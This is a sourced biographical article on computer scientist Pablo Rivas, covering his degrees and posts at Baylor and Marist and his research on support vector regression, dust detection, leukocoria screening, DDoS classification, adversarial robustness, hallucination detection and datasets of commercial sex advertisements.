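# Pablo Rivas: education, academic posts and research

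## Education and academic posts

Pablo Rivas is a computer scientist who works on machine learning, in which programs find patterns in data and use them to make predictions or decisions, and on responsible AI, which aims to make AI systems fair, accountable, transparent and safe. He is an associate professor of computer science at Marist University in Poughkeepsie, New York, where he leads the Rivas AI Lab, according to his Marist faculty profile, *Pablo Rivas*. Before that he worked twice at Baylor University in Waco, Texas, first as a postdoctoral researcher and later as an assistant professor.

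Outside his research papers, Rivas is probably best known for *Deep Learning for Beginners* (Packt, 2020), a 416-page textbook with worked Python code that introduces the branch of machine learning that uses large amounts of data and computing power. Baylor University's *Meet Baylor's expert on artificial intelligence and deep learning* (2021) presented him to general readers largely through that book. Baylor's *How Baylor is leading out when it comes to AI and ethics* (2025) emphasised ethics instead, describing him as a leader among its professors on the ethical questions that technology raises and as Baylor's site director for the Center on Responsible Artificial Intelligence and Governance (CRAIG), a research centre that four universities share.

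In *Pablo Rivas* (2025), an interview for Baylor University's podcast Baylor Connections, Rivas divided his research into natural language processing (the use of computers to analyse or produce human language), computer vision, cybersecurity and AI ethics. He said he was proudest of his research in AI ethics.

The computer science bibliography dblp lists his work under both Pablo Rivas and Pablo Rivas-Perea, in the entry *Pablo Rivas 0001*. Most of the papers there from before 2015 use the longer name.

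Most of the dates in the table come from Baylor University's *Dr. Pablo Rivas*, a faculty profile that was still online in September 2025. The entries for the seminary degree and the return to Marist are based on other evidence.

| Dates | Degree or post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2008 | Systems integrator engineer | TRW Automotive |
| 2004 | BS, computer science | Nogales Institute of Technology |
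| 2006 | MS, electrical engineering | Chihuahua Institute of Technology |
| 2009 | Graduate research intern | NASA Goddard Space Flight Center |
| 2011 | PhD, electrical and computer engineering | University of Texas at El Paso |
| 2012–2015 | Postdoctoral research scientist | Baylor University |
| 2015 or shortly before | Seminary degree, probably a Master of Divinity | Truett Theological Seminary, Baylor University |
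| 2015–2020 | Assistant professor of computer science | Marist College |
| From 2020; no longer listed by August 2026 | Assistant professor of computer science | Baylor University |
| By November 2026 | Associate professor of computer science | Marist University (formerly Marist College) |

### Degrees in Mexico and Texas

Rivas earned his first two degrees, in 2004 and 2006, at public technical institutes in Nogales and Chihuahua, in northern Mexico. Throughout his studies he worked for TRW Automotive, a car parts maker that employed him from 2000 to 2008. He told Baylor in 2021 that he had fallen in love with AI 20 years earlier, which would have been in his first years at the company. Later biographies differ on how long he worked in industry. Marist's *Pablo Rivas*, a note on him as a keynote speaker, gives more than eight years as a software engineer, while CAHSI's *Pablo Rivas*, a profile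 from the Computing Alliance of Hispanic-Serving Institutions, gives a decade. The TRW dates fit the lower figure.

Sources differ slightly on the years of these two degrees. Baylor and Marist both give 2004 for the bachelor's and 2006 for the master's, while Eventible's *Pablo Rivas*, a first-person biography in a directory of conference speakers, gives 2003 and 2007. The table uses the universities' dates because their listings are more formal. However, both universities very likely copied the years from the same curriculum vitae, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent sources would provide.

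Rivas earned his doctorate at the University of Texas at El Paso. Marist lists "Post-Doctoral Fellow, Baylor University, 2015" first under his education, above the PhD, so a hasty reader could easily think the doctorate came from Baylor. A postdoctoral post is a temporary research job between a doctorate and a faculty position, and it confers no degree.

Sources also disagree on the year of Rivas's doctorate, which dblp gives as 2007 and Baylor as 2011. El Paso's repository holds the dissertation, Rivas Perea's *Algorithms for Training Large-Scale Linear Programming Support Vector Regression and Classification* (2011), a 333-page work on fitting a type of predictive model to datasets too large for the available computer. The university lists the degree as a Doctor of Philosophy in the Department of Electrical Engineering, awarded in 2011, with Jose G. Rosiles as advisor. The repository's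 exact date, 1 January, looks like a default for entries where the librarians had only a year. Rivas posted the abstract on his blog, pablorp80, on 3 October 2011 and offered a free copy of the dissertation to anyone who wanted to read it.

The 2007 date in dblp is a mistake, as it doesn't fit the rest of his career. He was still a graduate intern in 2009, and the two earliest papers dblp lists for him, both co-authored with Rosiles, are also from that year.

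He spent the ten-week internship at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in Greenbelt, Maryland, through a graduate programme at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. It led to his later work on recognising airborne dust in satellite images. Also in 2009, Texas Tech University gave him a research excellence award, which he attributes on Eventible to the university's medical school in El Paso.

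### The postdoctoral years and the seminary degree

Rivas moved to Baylor as a postdoctoral research scientist in 2012 and stayed until 2015. His work there included software that looks for signs of eye disease in ordinary photographs. He also earned a degree from Baylor's George W. Truett Theological Seminary. In the Baylor Connections interview, he said he became interested in the ethics of technology around 2015, "shortly after I finished my seminary degree here at Truett". He then took his first job as a professor, and he called a computer science professor with seminary training "a strange combo".

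He did not name the degree, and neither Baylor nor Marist includes it in his faculty profile. Eventible lists an "M.Div., Ministry Leadership" without a school or year. The M.Div., or Master of Divinity, is the usual professional degree for Protestant ministers in the United States. His statement and the Eventible entry together suggest that Rivas holds a Master of Divinity from Truett, which he finished in 2015 or shortly before, while he was a postdoctoral researcher on the same campus. This is an inference, since neither source names both the degree and the seminary. A remark from his next employer supports it. In Marist's *Do Ethics Apply to AI?* (2019), Roger Norton, then dean of computer science and mathematics, said that Rivas brought a unique perspective to AI ethics as an ordained minister and computer scientist.

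Despite this training, Rivas told Baylor Connections that he does not consider himself an ethics expert in the traditional, philosophical sense, and that his work in the field is "very, very applied". He kept up his connection with Truett Seminary, speaking there in May 2025 on AI and the church.

### Marist College and the return to Baylor

Marist College hired Rivas as an assistant professor of computer science in 2015. That November, he gave a talk to the college's Computer Society on support vector machines, the family of methods he had studied for his doctorate.

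He turned towards AI ethics after the college assigned him an undergraduate course called Computer Ethics. Going through the problems that technology raises, he found AI at the top of the list. By 2019 he was teaching "Technology, Ethics, and Society" to students from a range of majors. He liked the mix because students from other departments pushed the computer scientists to think about moral theory. He was also writing a book on ethics in technology and used the students' reactions to shape it. He had just signed the contract for another book, on deep learning, presumably the one that appeared the following year.

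In 2020 he returned to Baylor, again as an assistant professor of computer science. That November he spoke to the department's graduate seminar about how attackers can fool machine learning models. His recent courses there included Introduction to Machine Learning and Introduction to Data Mining. CAHSI also lists deep learning, with applications to language and images, among the subjects he taught.

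Rivas also directed the planning project for a Center for Standards and Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (CSEAI) from 2022. By January 2025 he was site director for CRAIG and was co-leading a Baylor research group on AI and data ethics with Neil Messer of the Department of Religion. Baylor's School of Engineering and Computer Science gave him its Outstanding Scholarship Award in 2024.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) made Rivas a senior member in 2018, while he was at Marist, and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) did so in 2022. CAHSI also describes him as a senior member of the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics (SIAM) but gives no year. He belongs to two honour societies, Eta Kappa Nu for electrical and computer engineering (2011) and Upsilon Pi Epsilon for computing (2021). Eventible lists him as an associate editor of the journal *IEEE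 Transactions on Technology and Society*, while Marist now lists him as a senior editor there.

### The present post

Rivas has returned to Marist University. On 29 November 2026, Marist listed him as Associate Professor of Computer Science, one rank above his earlier posts at Marist and Baylor. Marist does not say when he started.

In November 2025, a second Baylor University profile, *Dr. Pablo Rivas*, on the site of its online computer science programme, still listed him as an assistant professor, from 2020 to the present. *A Review of AI Applications in Lithium-Ion Batteries* (Ding, von Jouanne and colleagues, 2026), which Rivas co-wrote, lists him in Baylor's computer science department. The paper was submitted on 17 December 2025 and published the next month.

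On 10 August 2026, Baylor University's School of Engineering and Computer Science no longer listed Rivas in its faculty directory, although it still listed several of his co-authors, including Greg Hamerly and Erika Leal. By 5 December, Baylor had rearranged the directory by department, and Rivas was not under computer science or any other heading, so his absence is unlikely to be an oversight.

He therefore most likely left Baylor between mid-December 2025 and early August 2026. The December date is less certain, because web profiles go out of date and researchers often sign papers with the university where they did the work. He could have started at Marist any time up to late November 2026.

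The Eventible biography does not fit this sequence. In it, Rivas writes that he was "recently" an assistant professor at Baylor, and the text was already online in June 2025. But Baylor had described him as a current faculty member two months earlier, and did so again in September and November. One undated phrase in a speakers' directory is therefore poor evidence that he had left earlier.

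## Early research: support vector regression, dust detection and eye disease in photographs

Rivas used satellite images of dust storms to test the large-scale training methods from his dissertation. At Baylor, he later reused part of that work in his eye disease software.

### Support vector regression by linear programming

Regression fits a function that predicts a number, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, from known inputs. Support vector regression does this with a tolerance, written ε. It ignores errors smaller than ε and penalizes larger ones only for the part above ε. If ε is 0.5, a prediction that is off by 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.4.

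The model predicts by comparing a new input x with the examples it has already seen:

f(x) = Σⱼ βⱼ k(xⱼ, x) + b

In the linear programming version, training means finding the values that

minimise Σⱼ |βⱼ| + C Σᵢ (ξᵢ + ξᵢ′)

while satisfying these conditions for every example i:

yᵢ − f(xᵢ) ≤ ε + ξᵢ, f(xᵢ) − yᵢ ≤ ε + ξᵢ′, ξᵢ ≥ 0, ξᵢ′ ≥ 0

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| xᵢ, yᵢ | The inputs and the correct answer for training example i |
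| f(x) | The model's prediction for input x |
| k | The kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are |
| βⱼ | The weight of example j in the prediction |
| b | A constant that shifts all predictions up or down |
| ε | The tolerance |
| ξᵢ, ξᵢ′ | How far a prediction falls below or above the correct answer, beyond the tolerance |
| C | The price of each unit of error beyond the tolerance |

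The first sum keeps the weights small, so that the function does not fit every irregularity in the data. The second adds up the errors. In the example above, the prediction that is off by 0.9 adds 0.4 × C to the total.

The more common version penalises the square of the weights, as in the formula on MLweb's *Support Vector Regression* page. That makes it a quadratic problem, and *A tutorial on support vector regression* (Smola and Schölkopf, 2004) summarises training methods for problems of this type. Penalising absolute values instead makes the whole problem linear, because a solver can write each weight as the difference of two non-negative numbers and minimise their sum. It also tends to push many weights to exactly zero. The examples with non-zero weights are the support vectors, and the finished model can discard the rest.

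Before Rivas, Mangasarian and Musicant had written a similar problem as a linear program and solved it in chunks, in *Large Scale Kernel Regression via Linear Programming*. The problem is difficult because the kernel compares every example with every other, so 100,000 examples require ten billion comparisons.

In the dissertation, Rivas Perea split the variables and conditions into groups and solved a sequence of smaller linear programs. The method needed a good first group of examples. Support vectors tend to lie on the outer edge of each class, so Rivas ranked the examples by their distance from the middle of their class, adjusted for how widely the data spread in each direction (the Mahalanobis distance), and started with the most distant. This found the support vectors earlier and shortened training. Accuracy was comparable with that of other support vector methods, so the main gain was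 efficiency. Rivas returned to the ranking in *Accelerating the Training of an LP-SVR Over Large Datasets* (2020), which describes it as more efficient than methods that compute the outer edge itself, especially on large problems.

Two journal papers cover the main parts of the dissertation. Rivas wrote the first, on the training algorithm, with Juan Cota-Ruiz, an engineer at the Autonomous University of Ciudad Juárez, and it appeared in *Pattern Recognition Letters* in 2013. *A nonlinear least squares quasi-Newton strategy for LP-SVR hyper-parameters selection* (Rivas-Perea, Cota-Ruiz and Rosiles, 2014) is about choosing the model's settings. Jose-Gerardo Rosiles had been Rivas's doctoral advisor, and Greg Hamerly, a computer scientist at Baylor, mentored the work.

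The user must choose the settings, which are ε, C and any numbers the kernel needs, before training starts. Hsia and Lin's *Supplementary Materials for "Parameter Selection for Linear Support Vector Regression"* describes this choice as a two-level problem, because judging each combination of settings requires training a model. The usual solution is a grid search, which tries every combination from a list. With ten values for each of three settings, a grid search must train 1,000 models.

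The 2014 paper replaced the grid with a guided search. The search starts with settings from an existing formula; the paper cites one such method, from Cherkassky and Ma's *Practical selection of SVM parameters and noise estimation for SVM regression*. It then estimates how a small change in each setting would affect the model's error on new data. A quasi-Newton method uses these slopes, and how they change between steps, to set the direction and size of each move. A safeguard helps the search make progress even from a poor starting point.

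Rivas-Perea and colleagues tested the search on standard datasets for regression and for classification into two or more classes. In most cases it produced a lower error than the other search methods they tried, and its results varied little. They considered it better suited to large problems and said it could handle any number of settings. However, a search that follows slopes can stop at a good combination of settings and miss a better one that a grid search might have found. Qian and two co-authors (2023) reported in *Global relaxation-based LP-Newton method for multiple hyperparameter selection in support vector classification* that a different optimisation method beat grid search on both efficiency and accuracy.

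### Dust storms in satellite images

The dust project grew out of Rivas's 2009 internship at NASA, where he worked under James Tilton. Airborne dust harms people's lungs and causes traffic accidents by reducing visibility. Thick plumes are easy to see from space, but thin dust and dust over bright ground are much harder to see.

Rivas used images from MODIS, an instrument on NASA's Terra satellite that records 36 bands of light and heat. He chose four infrared bands, with wavelengths from about 3.7 to 12.3 micrometres. Dust changes the apparent temperature of a scene by different amounts in different bands, so older methods subtract one band from another and apply a fixed threshold. Rivas instead gave all four values for each pixel to a classifier trained on labelled examples to separate dust from everything else.

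Rivas-Perea, Rosiles and Chacon compared two classifiers in an early version, *Traditional and neural probabilistic multispectral image processing for the dust aerosol detection* (2010). A maximum likelihood classifier assumes that each class follows a bell curve and assigns each pixel to the class that makes it most probable. A probabilistic neural network, which estimates the shape of each class from stored examples, did better. In 2013, Rivas, Rosiles and Cota-Ruiz published a broader comparison in the *International Journal of Remote Sensing* that added standard and large-scale forms of support vector regression.

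More than a decade later, Rivas and Nurul Rafi, also at Baylor, reviewed the field in *A Review on Machine Learning Algorithms for Dust Aerosol Detection* (Rafi and Rivas, 2024), which is the source of the scores below. They credit the scores to three papers from 2010 in their table, but cite the 2013 article for the ranking in their text. The 2013 article is more likely to be the source of at least the support vector scores, since it covers both forms.

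| Method | Precision | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.526 | 0.678 | 0.488 |
| Feed-forward neural network | 0.766 | 0.841 | 0.629 |
| Probabilistic neural network | 0.808 | 0.882 | 0.704 |
| Support vector regression (linear programming) | 0.791 | 0.868 | 0.712 |
| Large-scale version of the same | 0.830 | 0.910 | 0.735 |

Precision is the share of pixels labelled as dust that were dust. AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a classifier gives a random dusty pixel a higher score than a random clear one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The large-scale version scored best on all three measures and took less than half the processing time of the probabilistic neural network, but its scores were only slightly better than the network's. According to Rafi and Rivas, the 2013 article found no significant difference between that network and support vector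 regression.

The accuracy figures are hard to interpret. Rafi and Rivas describe a dataset of 75 million pixels, about 97.5% of them background. A program that never reported dust would be 97.5% accurate on that data. The scores in the table cannot come from the full dataset, because a method with a precision of 0.83 would be at least 97% accurate on it, not the 91% in the table. The researchers probably scored a more balanced sample or averaged the results. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing the five methods than for predicting how well they would do on a typical image.

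Clouds limited the algorithm's practical use. On 18 March 2012, a severe dust storm hit El Paso and New Mexico. Thomas Gill, a dust storm expert, could not easily tell dust from cloud on the satellite image, so he asked Rivas to run the algorithm. Rivas explained on pablorp80 that it could not help much because he had trained it to treat every cloud as free of dust, assuming that clouds would spoil the heat signal.

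By 2015 Rivas had used the method to build a public website that mapped dust worldwide in near real time. Rivas-Perea, Rivas-Perea and colleagues (2015), in *Near Real-Time Dust Aerosol Detection with Support Vector Machines for Regression*, trained the model on more than 30 dust events over land and sea, some with clouds or fires in view. They reported over 90% accuracy during development. They gave no accuracy figure for the live service and described its performance only as "remarkable". In the 2024 review, Rafi and Rivas recommended newer deep learning methods for future work, including models that follow dust over time.

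### Leukocoria in ordinary photographs

Leukocoria is a white reflection from the pupil, often visible in flash photographs. It can be a sign of several eye diseases, including retinoblastoma, a childhood cancer. Parents can easily overlook it at first. Bryan Shaw, a chemist at Baylor, and others had examined photographs of nine children with retinoblastoma in *Colorimetric and Longitudinal Analysis of Leukocoria in Recreational Photographs of Children* (2013). One child's parents began to notice the reflections only about three months after they first appeared.

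As a postdoctoral researcher, Rivas worked with Shaw, Hamerly and Erich Baker, another Baylor computer scientist, on a program that could find leukocoria automatically. Rivas-Perea, Baker and colleagues (2014) published the results in *BMC Ophthalmology* as *Detection of leukocoria using a soft fusion of expert classifiers*. Baker and Hamerly later co-wrote papers with him on other subjects.

They collected photographs of 72 faces, which gave them 144 eyes: 54 with leukocoria and 90 healthy. The pictures came from different cameras in uncontrolled light, and the smallest eye image measured only 19 by 19 pixels. The method has seven steps:

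1. Software finds the face and the eyes, and a person or a program crops each eye to the circle of the iris.
2. The program splits the picture into its red, green and blue channels and handles each one separately.
3. It converts each channel into a set of wave patterns (a discrete cosine transform), removes the three broadest ones and converts the rest back. This evens out differences in lighting.
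4. It resizes every image to 32 by 32 pixels and puts the brightness values on a common scale.
5. It reduces the 1,024 pixel values to two numbers that keep as much of the variation between images as possible (a Karhunen–Loève transform).
6. Nine classifiers per channel, 27 in all, judge the eye from those two numbers. Each set of nine consists of three neural networks, four support vector machines and two simpler statistical methods.
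7. A "soft fusion" combines the 27 judgements into one.

The settings for the support vector machines came from the quasi-Newton search that Rivas had developed with Cota-Ruiz and Rosiles.

The fusion accounts for each classifier's certainty and its performance in earlier tests. It sorts the classifiers from most to least certain and considers the top one, then the top two, and so on. Each group's score is the certainty of its least certain member or the group's combined importance, whichever is lower. The highest group score becomes the final score, so a single confident classifier with a poor record cannot decide the outcome. For example, if three classifiers are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 certain of leukocoria, and the three groups have importances of 0.4, 0.75 and 1, the group scores are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.4, and the final score is 0.7.

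Rivas-Perea and colleagues tested the method by dividing the eyes at random into ten groups, then training on nine and testing on the tenth until each group had been the test set. They repeated this 100 times. Because they divided the eyes rather than the children, a child could have one eye in the training set and the other in the test set, which may have made the results better than they would be on new children.

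The paper's abstract gives an accuracy of 92%, but its results table gives 88.1%. The lower figure must be right, because the abstract also reports a true positive rate of 89% and a false positive rate of 11%. At those rates, the method classified about 89% of each group correctly, so its overall accuracy cannot be higher than that. The 92% may be the AUC, which was 0.918.

On average, the method missed about 6 of the 54 eyes with leukocoria and wrongly flagged about 11 of the 90 healthy ones. These counts assume that "positive" in the table means healthy. In the text, it means leukocoria, which would make the counts about 7 and 10, but the table's other figures only add up if it means healthy.

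The fusion did only slightly better than a simple majority vote, which was 87.6% accurate. One support vector machine that used only the green channel was more accurate than the fusion, at 88.7%, and missed about one fewer eye, though the fusion had a higher AUC (0.918 against 0.890). Rivas and his co-authors acknowledged that the green-channel classifier did better on most measures and suggested that the red channel had added noise. A likely reason is that healthy pupils often reflect red in flash photographs, so both kinds of eye can look bright in that channel.

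A missed case matters more than a false alarm because doctors can cure retinoblastoma if they find it early. Delay makes vision loss, harsher treatment and death more likely, whereas a false alarm usually leads only to some worry for the family and an eye examination. In a study of 1,632 patients that the paper cites, about 80% of diagnoses began when a relative saw leukocoria in a photograph.

False alarms would still be a serious problem in mass screening. Retinoblastoma affects only one or two in 30,000 newborns. At the error rate in this study, checking one photograph of each of 30,000 children would flag more than 7,000 healthy eyes.

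Rivas, Hamerly and Shaw continued the work with R. Henning in two conference papers in 2014. One used a convolutional neural network, a type of deep learning model suited to images, to recognise leukocoria, and the other was about locating the iris. Phone apps have since been used to detect leukocoria, with mixed results. *Effectiveness of smartphone technology for detection of paediatric ocular diseases*, a 2025 systematic review, covers two tests of an app called CRADLE. In one, the app caught 90% of cases but correctly cleared only 20% of people without the condition. In the other, it raised no false alarms but caught only 15% of cases.

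## Research at Marist and Baylor: network attacks, language models and online marketplaces

Rivas wrote his first papers after leaving Baylor in 2015 with earlier collaborators. Baylor University lists a 2016 article with Juan Cota-Ruiz on locating the sensors in a wireless network, and a 2017 article with Erich Baker on predicting monkeys' later drinking habits from how they started drinking. He then studied network security at Marist, and language models and online advertisements at Baylor. He came to rely mainly on neural networks, which he had used alongside support vector machines in the leukocoria study.

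### Denial-of-service attacks as pictures

In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many computers flood an online service with requests until it can no longer serve its real users. Simple defences raise an alarm when traffic passes a threshold, so a sudden surge of real visitors can trigger a false alarm. At Marist, Rivas worked with Casimer DeCusatis and a group of students to instead turn the traffic into pictures and train programs to recognise the ones that showed an attack.

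Oakley, LaFalce and colleagues collected the data for *Machine Learning for DDoS Attack Classification Using Hive Plots* (2019) with honeypots, decoy systems that attract attackers. The decoys imitated APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data, on a cloud network. The team recorded the time, country and source address of the traffic and plotted each on its own axis of a hive plot. Lines connect the three axes, so a flood of requests appears as a dense, dark band. The team trained a support vector machine and a convolutional neural network on labelled plots. In the abstract, they report "high accuracy rates" but give no figure.

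In 2020 Michael Guarino, Rivas and DeCusatis studied how such classifiers cope with adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a classifier err. Bragg, Dorsey and colleagues, including Rivas, returned to the problem at Baylor in *Robust DDoS-Attack Classification With 3D CNNs Against Adversarial Methods* (2025). They used 16,000 hive plots from Marist, half showing normal traffic and half showing attacks. These may include the 2019 images, since the axes show the same information.

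Bragg and colleagues grouped the plots into sequences of eight, each starting with no traffic and filling up as requests arrive. Their network looked for patterns within each plot and across time. They trained one version on unaltered plots and another on a mixture of unaltered and altered ones, then tested both on four kinds of input. Two of these came from adversarial attacks that use the model's own calculations to choose harmful changes, one in a single step and the other in many.

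| Test input | Accuracy, trained on unaltered plots | Accuracy, trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 100% | 99% |
| Rotated, skewed, zoomed or noisy | 50% | 98.5% |
| Single-step attack | 55% | 93.25% |
| Many-step attack | 55% | 98.5% |

The first version was no better than guessing on rotated and noisy plots. It caught every attack in that test only because it labeled every sequence an attack. The second version did far better, although it still missed about one DDoS attack in seven when the single-step method had altered the plots.

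The team also showed the network one frame at a time to test how early it could recognise an attack. Accuracy on unaltered plots was 50% for the first frame, which was empty, 98.75% for the fourth and 100% for the fifth. Bragg and colleagues estimated that raising the alarm at the fourth frame would catch over 97% of attacks and shorten the delay by nearly 60%. Accuracy at that frame fell to about 90% against the many-step attack.

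These results come from simulated traffic. A perfect score after three passes through the training data suggests that normal and hostile traffic looked very different in this dataset, and real traffic is unlikely to be so easy to separate. The second version was trained and tested on the same kinds of alteration, so the results do not show how it would handle a new kind. The tests also altered the plots directly, whereas a real attacker can change only the traffic behind them, so some of the altered plots may not correspond to any possible traffic.

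### Adversarial examples and a capped function

At Baylor, Rivas's most frequent co-author on adversarial examples was Korn Sooksatra. By June 2024, dblp listed ten of their joint papers, on subjects from encryption to the effect of adversarial training on fairness. One of these, *Is ReLU Adversarially Robust?* (Sooksatra, Hamerly and Rivas, 2024), examines whether ReLU, a standard part of neural networks, makes them easier to fool.

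That part is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a function that each artificial neuron applies to its total input z. It turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Because ReLU has no upper limit, a tiny change in an image can grow as it passes from layer to layer, until it changes the final answer. Sooksatra and colleagues therefore added a cap, β:

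a(z) = max(0, min(z, β))

With β set to 0.1, an input of 0.08 passes through unchanged, while an input of 5 comes out as 0.1.

They tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using small networks with two hidden layers. The table gives the accuracy of networks trained only on unaltered digits. The Carlini–Wagner attack in the last column has no fixed limit on how much it can change an image.

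| Cap (β) | Unaltered digits | Single-step attack | Many-step attack | Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 41.8% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 1 | 98.5% | 41.2% | 7.5% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 98.1% | 68.0% | 39.8% | 5.6% |
| 0.01 | 97.9% | 92.4% | 89.6% | 8.1% |

A cap of 1 did not help. The lowest cap raised accuracy under the many-step attack from under 10% to about 90%, and lowered accuracy on unaltered digits by less than one percentage point. Adding adversarial training raised accuracy under that attack to about 96%.

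The capped networks may be less robust than these figures suggest. The single-step and many-step attacks follow slopes, which measure how much the model's error changes when a pixel changes. Above the cap the function is flat, so there is no slope to follow. Sooksatra and colleagues treated flat regions close to the original image as a sign of robustness, because these attacks can go no further once they reach one. But harmful changes may still exist nearby, and an attack that does not need slopes could find them.

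Two of their results support this doubt. The Carlini–Wagner attack still defeated every network more than 90% of the time, which they attribute to its freedom to make larger changes. And in the networks that combined the lowest cap with adversarial training, the single-step attack did more damage than the many-step one. More steps should normally make an attack stronger, so the many-step attack probably failed to find the most damaging changes. The 2025 hive-plot study has the same reversal.

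The cap also limits learning, because training follows slopes too. When the cap was very low, some networks failed to learn the digits properly. The authors expected worse problems in large image classifiers and presented the fixed cap as a starting point.

### Detecting hallucinations from token probabilities

Language models sometimes produce fluent statements that are false or that their source material does not support, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Model Generation*, Quevedo, Rivas and colleagues (2024) tested whether four numbers derived from token probabilities are enough to detect these statements. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability.

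The method uses an evaluator model, which can be different from the model that wrote the text. The evaluator reads the question or source document and then the answer, token by token. At each position, the program records the probability the evaluator assigned to the token that actually came next.

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the answer is "It is Sydney". The evaluator might give "It" a probability of 0.60, "is" 0.90 and "Sydney" 0.12. The most probable tokens at the three positions are "It", "is" and "Canberra", and "Canberra" has a probability of 0.70. The least probable token at each position has a probability close to zero. The table compares this answer with the correct one, treating each word as one token.

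| Feature | How to calculate it | "It is Canberra" | "It is Sydney" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum token probability | Lowest probability of any token in the answer | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Average token probability | Mean probability of the answer's tokens | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Maximum probability deviation | Largest gap between the evaluator's favourite token and the token in the answer | 0 | 0.58 |
| Minimum probability spread | Smallest gap between the evaluator's most and least likely tokens | 0.60 | 0.60 |

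For "Sydney", the deviation is 0.70 − 0.12 = 0.58. The spread is the same for both answers because it depends on how sure the evaluator was at its least certain position, which was the first word. (The paper's text describes the spread as a maximum, but its name and formula both make it a minimum.)

A classifier then uses the four numbers to predict whether the answer is a hallucination. Quevedo and colleagues tried logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons each. Logistic regression multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The neural network can also learn from combinations of the numbers.

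Their main test used HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs correct answers with hallucinated ones. They trained on 10% of the examples for each task and tested on the rest. The table shows the neural network's best accuracy across seven evaluators, next to the best earlier result the paper lists.

| Task | Best evaluator | Accuracy | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising documents | OPT and GPT-J | 98% | 58.5% (ChatGPT) |
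| Answering questions | BART | 95% | 69.8% (Claude 2) |
| Dialogue based on supplied facts | BART, OPT and GPT-J | 66% | 72.4% (ChatGPT) |

BART is much smaller than several of the other evaluators, so a good evaluator doesn't have to be large. But the comparison with earlier results favours the new method because it was trained on labelled HaluEval examples. The earlier results came from general-purpose models given only instructions and perhaps a few examples.

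A more serious weakness of the high scores is that accuracy on summaries rose from 77% to 99% when Quevedo and colleagues hid the source document from BART. Without the document, the summaries could not be checked against it, so the classifier must have used some other difference between the true and false summaries, probably one that arose from how the benchmark's makers had generated them. The researchers checked their code for errors, found none and suggested a similar explanation.

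Results on other data were weaker. On general user queries, the neural network was 81% accurate but had an F1 score of only 1%. F1 combines the share of real cases a classifier finds with the share of its detections that are correct, so the network had chosen the more common label almost every time. On HELM, a set of sentences from six language models, the method beat the leading detector, MIND, for only one of the six. On True-False, a collection of simple factual statements, its accuracy ranged from 38% to 57%, about the same as guessing. A method that reads a model's internal activity scored between 69% and 92% on the same statements. The authors called this a major weakness and recommended giving future detectors the same test.

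True-False points to a basic limit of the approach. A statement can have a low probability because it is false, but also because its wording is unusual or the fact is obscure. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a model can also assign a high probability to a false statement, which a detector that looks for uncertainty will miss.

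The paper appeared in Springer's 2024 proceedings of a computer science congress, according to the reference list of *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025). Later researchers have used the probabilities without reducing them to a few summary numbers. Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), in *HALT*, cite the Baylor paper as an example of methods that discard information about how uncertainty rises and falls through an answer. Their detector uses a small neural network to read the 20 highest probabilities at each position, in order. It still makes many mistakes, with an F1 score of 0.67, but the best classifier that used only summary statistics reached 0.43 on the same data. The comparison did not include the Baylor classifier, so the result is evidence against the general approach but does not measure Rivas's method directly.

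### Signs of crime in online advertisements

Rivas was principal investigator on a $314,284 grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) to look for signs of crime on websites where people sell to each other, such as Craigslist. In *Baylor Researchers Lead Interdisciplinary Team Identifying Illicit Activity Online in NSF-Funded Grant*, Smith (2022) announced the award for Baylor in October 2022 and gave its end date as April 2024. It was an EAGER grant, which supports experimental work that may not succeed. Rivas expected the team to find signs of human trafficking in the advertisements, but acknowledged that it might not.

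His partners came from several fields:

- Tomas Cerny, a software engineering researcher at Baylor who later moved to the University of Arizona
- Laurie Giddens of the University of North Texas and Stacie Petter of Wake Forest University, who study information systems
- Gisela Bichler, a criminal justice researcher at California State University San Bernardino
- Javier Turek, a machine learning researcher at Intel Labs

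Baylor University's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a two-stage plan. The team would first use natural language processing to find suspicious signs in the text of advertisements and in marketplace policies, then adapt what it learned to stolen car parts.

The trafficking work began with a shortage of data. Rodriguez and Rivas (2023), in *Combatting Human Trafficking in the Cyberspace*, explain that identifying real cases requires academics, police and sometimes victims to work together, which is hard to coordinate. Researchers therefore often rely on indirect signs. Rivas, Cerny and colleagues (2024), in *On the Challenges of Creating Datasets for Analyzing Commercial Sex Advertisements*, describe a largely automatic way to do this, which they developed over two years.

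The team collected 5,053,249 advertisements from a commercial sex website. About 90% repeated the text of others, which left 515,865 unique advertisements. A language model picked out details such as phone numbers and social media accounts. Standard tools handled the unusual spellings, emojis and mixtures of words and digits poorly, so the team trained its own on 1,810 advertisements it had labelled.

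The program linked any two advertisements that shared a phone number or account. Links can also be indirect. If advertisement A shares a phone number with B, and B shares a social media account with C, all three belong to one group even though A and C have nothing in common. Most groups were tiny. The program found no link for 184,877 advertisements, while 80 groups had between 100 and 1,000 members and one had more than 1,000. (The paper gives a total of 287,192 groups, but the rows of its table add up to 242,003.)

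The team used these groups to create two kinds of label. For organised activity, it labelled pairs of advertisements as connected or not, and discarded pairs with nearly identical text so that a future model could not succeed just by spotting copies. For trafficking risk, it considered how many different identifiers appeared and whether the locations were more than 300 miles apart.

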